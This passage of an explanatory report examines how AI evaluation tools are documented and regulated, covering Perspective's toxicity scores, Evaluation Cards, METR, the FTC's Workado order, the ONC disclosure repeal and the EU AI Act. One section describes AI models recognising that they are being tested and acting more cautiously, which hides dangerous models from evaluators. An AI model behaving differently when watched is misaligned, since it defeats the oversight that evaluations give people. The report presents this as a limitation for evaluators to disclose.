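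Much of that text was about particular groups of people. Welbl and colleagues trained one model after removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.05, which left 22% of the documents. Of the model's continuations that still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about or by marginalised groups. Perspective rated the model's responses to tweets in African-American English as more toxic than its responses to other tweets, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

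Hartmann and colleagues argue that such errors are hard to notice when the same tool filters the training data and grades the finished model. If Perspective wrongly scores text in a dialect as toxic, the filter removes that text, the model stops producing the dialect, and the model's score improves. An independent check, such as the human ratings at DeepMind, would reveal that the dialect had been lost.

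### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw regularly retrained Perspective, which makes sense for moderation because slang and insults change. But it did not let users choose a fixed version, and it said it could not announce every update. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues ran the same RealToxicityPrompts texts through the tool again for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676.

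This also affected a well-known ranking of language models, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022). HELM scored each model when it was added, so the ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models, only about six months after HELM began, 24 changed position on the main toxicity measure. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models were hardly affected, and many of those came from Cohere, where the researchers worked.

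Users also disagreed about what a score meant. *RealToxicityPrompts* treats it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite technical documentation showing that Jigsaw adjusts the scores to a dataset in which half the texts are toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% probability in that dataset, it means only about 11% in similar material where 5% of texts are toxic. Researchers who set a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 were therefore accepting much less certainty than a 50% or 70% probability of toxicity.

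Jigsaw bears some responsibility for this, along with its users. It published model cards and advice on thresholds, which was more than most competitors did, but Hartmann and colleagues report that its documentation left out important facts, such as that the tool scored only the first 501 characters of each text. Jigsaw also encouraged researchers to use Perspective. If the FDA's approach to intended use applied, that encouragement could count as evidence that Jigsaw intended the tool for more than comment moderation.

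Publishing Perspective's limitations may even have helped it spread beyond comments into model evaluation. HELM's developers preferred it to newer detectors because other researchers had analysed it thoroughly and "its limitations are well-acknowledged". That is defensible, since a tool with known faults can be safer than one with unknown faults. In Jigsaw's favour, Hartmann and colleagues argue that critics found so many faults partly because the company published so much, so the volume of criticism does not prove that secretive competitors were better.

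Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw gives lower demand for a standalone tool as a reason and offers no direct help with switching to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a record, but these can't be used to score a new model. They also warn that measurements made with OpenAI's free moderation service could become impossible to repeat, because the model behind its "latest" label can change.

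### Evaluation Cards and the package insert

*Evaluation Cards*, released in June 2026, is an attempt to document test results rather than models. Its developers reviewed 52 papers, interviewed practitioners and built software that gathers information about each result from public sources. The software then checks whether somebody else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Researchers see the technical details, while other readers get a summary with the headings "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for".

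| Package insert | Closest part of Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Goals, intended uses and the ability the benchmark is meant to measure |
| Specimen and procedure | Prompt and model settings, with extra fields for AI agents |
| Limitations | Known limitations, including contamination, gaming and awareness |
| Performance characteristics | Evidence of validity, and differences between reported scores |
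| Name of the maker | Whether the model's developer or an outsider reported the score |
| Date of last revision | Whether the benchmark is current, out of use or superseded |

Diagnostic test inserts and Evaluation Cards cover similar topics. A test's maker writes the insert and is legally responsible for it, whereas software compiles most of an Evaluation Card from whatever others have published. Nobody has to complete the card, it has no pass mark, and there is no penalty for missing information. Its advantage over an insert is that it shows an outsider's result next to the developer's own.

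The developers applied the format to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 sets.

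The typical benchmark had only three of the 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%), but this figure probably overstates how much the makers left undocumented. Much of the information comes from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which had entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the rest, a blank field may mean that the software did not find a document, as in the audits that *ES-Trace* criticises. The field for whether a benchmark is still current was empty in every case, but it relies on voluntary submissions to a new system. The missing test settings are stronger evidence of a real problem, though developers may have published them somewhere the software did not look.

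### Whether a benchmark score means what it appears to mean

Complete documentation does not make a benchmark valid. A test of "reasoning" or "safety" is valid only if a higher score reflects more of that quality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, who found weaknesses in the benchmarks' definitions of what they measured, choice of tasks and scoring. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so some published differences between models may be due to chance.

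Perspective can perform poorly when its definition of toxicity doesn't match what users want to measure. In a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, researchers compared its scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility. Even at the best threshold, the F1 score was only 0.33. A politician can be uncivil without writing anything that Perspective would score as toxic.

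The procedure also matters, because a score is as hard to use without it as a blood test result is without the method. In the original RealToxicityPrompts method, a model's continuation was only 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Welbl and colleagues found that this could leave too little context to judge toxicity. The cut-off could also cut a harmless word down to a vulgar one and cause a false flag. With longer continuations, Perspective's scores tended to match human ratings better.

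The number of continuations generated for each prompt also changes what a toxicity score means. One RealToxicityPrompts measure is the share of prompts for which Perspective flags at least one of 25 continuations. DeepMind's unfiltered model scored 44% on non-toxic prompts. If each prompt in that 44% produced only one flagged continuation, Perspective flagged as few as 1.8% of all the continuations. HELM's main toxicity measure is a share of all continuations, so a reader who compared the two kinds of score would badly misjudge the models.

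A benchmark's name may not show which test a model took. *Evaluation Cards* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, scoring 99.4% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The software traces that score to the advanced section of one version, MATH-500. Safety benchmarks often cover several categories of risk, so a good overall score can hide a poor result in the category a deployer cares about.

### Models that recognise a test

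Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested, for instance because a scenario is artificial or resembles published benchmarks. If it then acts more carefully, the test measures how it behaves when examined, but the people who rely on the result want to know how it will behave afterwards. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the model may have learned during training to answer certain kinds of prompt cautiously.

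A model's ability to recognise a test resembles the interference that a blood test's maker has to disclose. Suppose an evaluation detects 70% of dangerous models when they do not recognise the test. If half of the dangerous models recognise it and behave well, its sensitivity falls to 35%. The evaluation will then clear more models, so the results will look better even though it misses more of the dangerous ones. Test awareness should therefore be listed among an evaluation's limitations, even when nobody can measure it exactly.

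A maker could report how often a model's outputs referred to being tested and whether its behaviour changed in more realistic scenarios. The first figure is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without its outputs showing this. *Evaluation Cards* groups test awareness with contamination, where the training data included the test questions. Contamination mostly inflates ability scores, while test awareness is a greater concern in tests of whether a model behaves safely.

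### Makers that limit what others may claim

MLCommons, a non-profit organisation, publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that checks how AI systems respond to dangerous or harmful requests. The 2024 paper *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* states that this early version of the benchmark "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems". This warning is closer to a contraindication than to a limitation, because it rules out the use that the benchmark's name suggests.

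Version 1.0, released in December 2024, grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most of the grades compare a system's rate of unacceptable responses with that of reference models. "Good" means that a system gives unacceptable responses about as often as the reference models, which doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable for a particular product. A company could advertise the grade accurately and still mislead customers who take it as a guarantee of safety.

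MLCommons can restrain such advertising for MLPerf, its older benchmark of computing speed. Companies that want to use the MLPerf trademark must follow MLCommons' rules on publishing results and say so if MLCommons has not verified a score. A private organisation that owns a name companies want to use can therefore control some claims without a law. It has much less control over a journalist or customer who repeats a score without the conditions.

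METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relies on explanation to keep its results from being misread. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would take. METR has cautioned that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time. A model may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and the tasks come mainly from software and related fields.

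The 50% success rate is just as easy to overlook. A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to fail half of the two-hour tasks in METR's collection, which would be unacceptable for most jobs. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which in its original 2025 study were about a fifth as long. The 80% figure is the better starting point for anyone planning to rely on a model.

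## Legal duties on AI tool makers and their results so far

METR and MLCommons published cautions about their results voluntarily, and most model cards are voluntary too. Several researchers want governments to make such statements compulsory, and regulators have already begun to control what some AI makers claim and disclose. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered a detector company to stop advertising accuracy it could not prove. Another US agency required developers of hospital software to describe their predictive tools, but has since repealed the requirement, effective December 28, 2026. The EU's AI Act puts duties on users as well as makers, but the main duties do not start until December 2027.

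### Proposals for AI labels

The public health researcher Elaine Nsoesie and the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi propose "responsible use" labels for medical AI in *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (2024). They base the idea on prescription drug labels, which list what a drug is for, when not to use it and what side effects to expect. In an interview with MIT News the same year, Ghassemi said that developers should state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. For example, a model trained on hospital records from before COVID-19 may perform worse on later patients. She wanted developers and deployers to write the label before using a model on people, and government agencies to help check the claims on it.

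Checking the evidence behind a label matters as much as the label's format. A drug label summarises evidence that the FDA has reviewed, whereas most AI developers choose their own tests and which results to report. Even a reviewed label has a limited effect on how people use a product, since American doctors can legally prescribe drugs off-label, and the boxed warning on cisapride barely changed which patients received it.

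The law professor Sara Gerke makes a more detailed proposal in *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2023). The FDA had already authorised hundreds of AI devices but had no labelling standards specifically for them. Gerke lists eleven kinds of information that a label should contain, including indications for use, details of the datasets, the model's limitations, warnings, and privacy and security. She suggests a layout like the nutrition panel on packaged food, and says the label should be updated if the model continues to learn after sale.

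Updating a detector's label would help keep its performance figures current, but a university might read the label in September and hold a misconduct hearing in March, when the label describes a different model. The maker would have to keep old versions of the label and tell customers what had changed.

In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, attributes much of the FDA's influence to its power to keep products off the market, which gives companies a strong reason to produce evidence. Makers of glucose meters, for example, needed data on critically ill patients only if they sought clearance for use in those patients. By the same reasoning, a law that only required companies to print their detectors' known limitations would yield little information from a company that had never tested its detector on second-language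 writers.

### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sells a tool for detecting whether AI wrote a piece of online text. It advertised the detector as 98% accurate and said it had developed it using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged in an April 2025 complaint that the model behind the detector had been trained to classify only academic writing. Independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

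Workado's users submitted marketing text, which was the wrong population for the detector. The company had encouraged this use, so reading its claims more carefully would not have helped them. A truthful statement that the model was for academic writing might have prevented the misuse, because a marketing firm has no reason to buy a tool that does not work on marketing text.

Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether he is right depends on what the 53% measures, which the FTC describes in two ways. Its announcement calls the figure accuracy on general-purpose content, which suggests a mixture of human and AI writing. But the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes it as accuracy in classifying non-academic AI-generated text. That would make it the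 detector's sensitivity, with no false positive rate given. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human text, it would be right 74% of the time on an equal mixture of human and AI text, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Even if 53% is the overall accuracy, it does not measure the risk to honest writers. On an equal mixture of AI and human text, a detector that flags 16% of the AI text and 10% of the human text is 53% accurate, and so is one that flags 95% of the AI text and 89% of the human text. Both results would disprove Workado's advertising, but the second detector would lead to far more false accusations.

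Workado agreed to a settlement, and the FTC approved the final order 3-0 in August 2025 after receiving two public comments. Workado may make claims about how well its AI detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it already has reliable evidence for them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for the next three years. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

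The version published for comment covers detectors for images and video as well as text, and generally lasts 20 years. It requires Workado to describe its evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. The evidence must also be timely.

### What the Workado order leaves alone

Workado can comply with the published terms by making no accuracy claims. A diagnostic company does not have that option, because its package insert is compulsory. The terms prohibit false statements but do not require Workado to report a false positive rate, identify the kinds of writer in its tests or list uses to avoid.

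The order also does not cover customers' conduct. If a publisher refuses to pay a freelance writer because of a false flag, the publisher has not violated the order, and the order gives the writer no remedy. Workado's email about the settlement may persuade some customers to reconsider, but it goes only to them, not to the people whose writing they judged. None of the nine provisions in the proposed order requires anyone to review past decisions.

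The FTC's reasoning resembles the American rule on a medical device's intended use. The agency judged the detector by Workado's advertising and the text customers submitted, rather than by the task the model was trained for. However, the FTC had a precise claim to test. A company that promises only to "support informed decisions" gives a regulator much less to disprove, even if it sells to the same customers for the same purpose.

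Other detector companies face the same general ban on deceptive advertising, so the case may have made them more careful, but a single settlement cannot show whether it did. Researchers would have to compare the companies' claims before and after the order, and check whether those that became more careful had better evidence or just used vaguer wording.

### Compulsory disclosures in hospital software

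The US government also tried a duty much closer to a package insert. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software. Developers take part voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to participate in some Medicare programmes. The HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) added requirements for "decision support interventions", which are tools that help clinicians make decisions.

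From January 2025, developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule. Typical tools warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, or estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital. The attributes included the tool's intended use and population, its known risks and limits, its performance and how the developer had validated it. They also covered the training data, who paid for the tool and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

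Unlike a paper insert, these disclosures were inside the software, so a hospital could not lose them, and users could record or modify entries. They also covered a broad range of tools, including large language models and models that predict opioid overdoses or the number of available beds, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, an association for health information technology. But Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied only to tools that came with certified software. A similar tool from a company outside the programme could come with no such information.

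### ONC's reasons for repeal

On December 29, 2025, less than a year after hospitals gained access to the disclosures, ONC proposed removing them. Its first reason, given in the Federal Register (2025), was that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or modified an entry. It also knew of no case in which the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

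When ONC introduced the duty, it estimated that hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis tools and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later said that the expected benefits were not appearing, and concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when deciding whether to use a tool.

This is weak evidence that nobody used the disclosures. A hospital committee has no particular reason to publish that it read a vendor's description, and large hospitals do not replace clinical software every year. Developers could have counted how often users opened the relevant screens, but the proposal contains no such count. ONC already had a scheme called Insights for collecting usage figures from developers. In April 2025 it limited that reporting to a single measure, on the use of apps, according to its fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

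ONC did have usage figures for other functions it proposed to drop. Customers of Epic, a large supplier of health records software, had used one function to reconcile 66 million medications with records from elsewhere. ONC took this wide use as a sign that the function no longer needed a federal requirement. Only 35 of 707 certified products supported sending a certain kind of privacy tag, and ONC took this low uptake as a sign that the function had little value. Evidence that thousands of people had read the AI disclosures might therefore not have persuaded ONC to keep requiring them.

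ONC claimed that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information, citing an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, whose members develop health record software. These companies can see how customers use their products, but they also had to pay for compliance, and they wrote the letter less than four months after the duty began. The claim is still plausible, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has little time to study how the model was validated.

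The developers' stronger argument was about unequal treatment. They called it unacceptable that certified products faced strict rules while health AI sold by many other technology companies did not. ONC acknowledged that its legal powers prevented it from treating similar products alike. Laboratory-developed tests create the same problem in diagnostics. Extending the duty to all sellers would also have removed the unfairness, but ONC could not impose it on companies outside its programme.

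The repeal also followed a change of president. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of measures taken under his predecessor's AI policy, and ONC said removing the disclosures would comply with that order. ONC noted that it had first proposed the disclosures more than six months before the earlier policy existed, but said the two had similar aims. Because political priorities and industry costs were also reasons for the repeal, it is a poor measure of whether the disclosures worked.

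### The final rule and the objections to it

ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. It removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). One of the revised criteria contained the AI disclosures. Under the programme, developers will no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the tools' risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

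The health department values the savings at $1.55 billion, roughly what $108.1 million a year forever would be worth today at a 7% discount rate. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show the cost of the AI disclosures and is not properly comparable with the $3 billion that ONC once expected from better sepsis tools.

Most people who commented on the disclosures opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC had looked for the wrong readers, because the information was needed by the committees and safety teams that choose a tool and check it later, rather than by clinicians at the bedside. Those teams could use the disclosures to compare what a developer had promised with what the tool did. Without them, a hospital has to ask for the same information in its contract.

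This is the usual defence of disclosure, that a few expert readers can protect everyone else. An example of a hospital that rejected or changed a tool because of what it read in the disclosures would make the defence more convincing, but Nonalgorithmic does not give one. However, the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) described the disclosures as some of the only federal transparency safeguards for healthcare AI. Many of the tools fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves a federal nondiscrimination rule as the main protection.

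ONC accepted a similar argument about bargaining power when it decided on privacy rules. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that supports the final rule, reports that ONC had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. Small and rural providers were especially worried that they might not be able to get developers to include these features in a contract. Gayed defends the different treatment of AI by arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security for themselves, but it is hard to see why a small hospital would find it easier to verify an algorithm's training data.

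The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record software companies, welcomed ONC's adoption of several of its recommendations but did not mention the AI disclosures. Developers may continue to provide the disclosures voluntarily, particularly to large customers. If they do, researchers could compare hospitals that still receive them with those that do not, although the two groups would probably differ in size and technical staff.

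Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repeal with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Medicare officials monitored the pilot and in its first three months sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians changed only refusals, they reversed 22 of every 38, or 58%. An intended-use statement could not have included that figure, because officials had to collect it while the tool was in use. The public learned of it only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

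### How the EU AI Act connects makers and users

Neither American measure requires users to follow a maker's instructions. The EU's AI Act does, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act's structure comes from European product safety law, which also covers diagnostic tests.

The maker, or provider, defines a tool's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, through its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. A company therefore cannot advertise a detector for university exams and rely on a line in the instructions that excludes them. The provider of a high-risk system must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under Article 9, it must reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, rather than rely on a warning. It must also add controls for the risks that remain and give deployers information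 and, where appropriate, training.

Under Article 13, the instructions must include the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, and known circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also include performance for the groups the system is meant to be used on. This last requirement could fill the gap in Turnitin's FAQ on second-language writers if the Act treated the detector as high-risk.

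Article 26 then requires the deployer to take appropriate steps to use the system according to those instructions. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system on the Act's list to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them. An accused student could therefore learn how the university had used a score, even if the instructor had not shared the report.

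Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, generally whichever is higher. Each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a public university might face no fine, or a much smaller one than the company that sold it the detector.

No regulator has yet enforced these high-risk duties. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as those in education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, the Act is an example of how a legislature might connect a label to its users, but it provides no evidence about whether they would obey the label.

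### Which detectors, classifiers and benchmarks are high-risk

Medical AI is a relatively clear case. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Aboy, Minssen and Vayena, 2024) analyses how the Act applies alongside the rules for medical devices. Under the text adopted in 2024, AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if those rules require an outside body to assess it. For most other tools, the classification depends on whether Annex III of the Act lists their intended purpose.

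| Tool and intended purpose | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI detector for catching cheating in exams | High-risk | The list covers detecting prohibited student behaviour "during tests" |
| AI detector for coursework essays | Unclear | Coursework may not count as a test |
| AI detector for filtering job applications | High-risk | The list covers filtering applications and evaluating candidates |
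| Safety classifier for an ordinary chatbot | Not high-risk | The list has no general entry for content moderation |
| Benchmark made of questions and a scoring rule | Not high-risk | It is not itself an AI system |

The uncertainty about coursework matters because universities mainly use detectors on essays that students write without supervision. Any graded essay is arguably a test of what a student has learned, but "during tests" suggests a period when somebody can monitor students, and a detector examines an essay after the student submits it. Another entry covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. A detector does not grade an essay, although a university may give a mark of zero after finding misconduct.

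A provider could also use an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare information for a human assessment. Turnitin describes its score as data to help educators decide, which fits that exemption fairly well. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a regulator might decide that judging whether a student wrote an essay is profiling. National authorities can challenge a provider's view that its product is exempt.

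A safety classifier could become high-risk in a narrower set of cases. It may count as a safety component if it performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a talking toy that needs outside assessment. The same classifier in an ordinary chatbot would not count, so a deployer that downloads Llama Guard 4 for its website would have no duty under these provisions to follow Meta's advice about elections or defamation.

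The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. But the high-risk rules do not require a benchmark's developer to state its intended use or error rates, as a package insert does for a diagnostic test. An AI model used to mark benchmark answers may count as an AI system, but marking another model's answers is not on the list of high-risk uses either.

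### When a user becomes the provider

Article 25 is the Act's closest equivalent to the CLIA rule, which makes laboratories responsible for proving that off-label tests work. If a deployer changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, the law treats the deployer as its provider. The deployer then has to manage the system's risks, prepare technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A university might have to do all this if it used a general chatbot to identify cheating in exams. It is uncertain how courts would treat a university that used the chatbot this way without modifying the software.

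Unlike a departure from a test's label under CLIA, a change of purpose under Article 25 matters only if it brings the system into a high-risk category. A literary magazine could ignore the maker's advice and reject every story a detector flagged without taking on new duties, because choosing fiction is not on the list of high-risk uses.

CLIA lets a laboratory depart from a test's label if it meets certain requirements, but the Act gives no similar option to the deployer of a system that is already high-risk. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions or, if it substantially modifies the system, may have to take on the provider's duties. The instructions are therefore more binding than a diagnostic label, even when they are too cautious, as doctors said the warning about critically ill patients was.

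A provider can also protect itself through its wording. When a deployer becomes the new provider of a system, the original provider must normally cooperate and give it the necessary information. But the original provider does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A detector company could therefore exclude exams from its detector's intended purpose and, if its advertising matched, stay outside the high-risk rules. A university that used the detector in exams anyway could become responsible for documenting a model without having seen its training data.

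Few universities could do that work. Some might stop using detectors in exams, and others might interpret the law narrowly, as the University of Toledo's hospital did with the term "critically ill". If "tests" means only supervised exams, a university could keep running every coursework essay through a detector without following the high-risk rules, although a false accusation over coursework can harm a student just as much.
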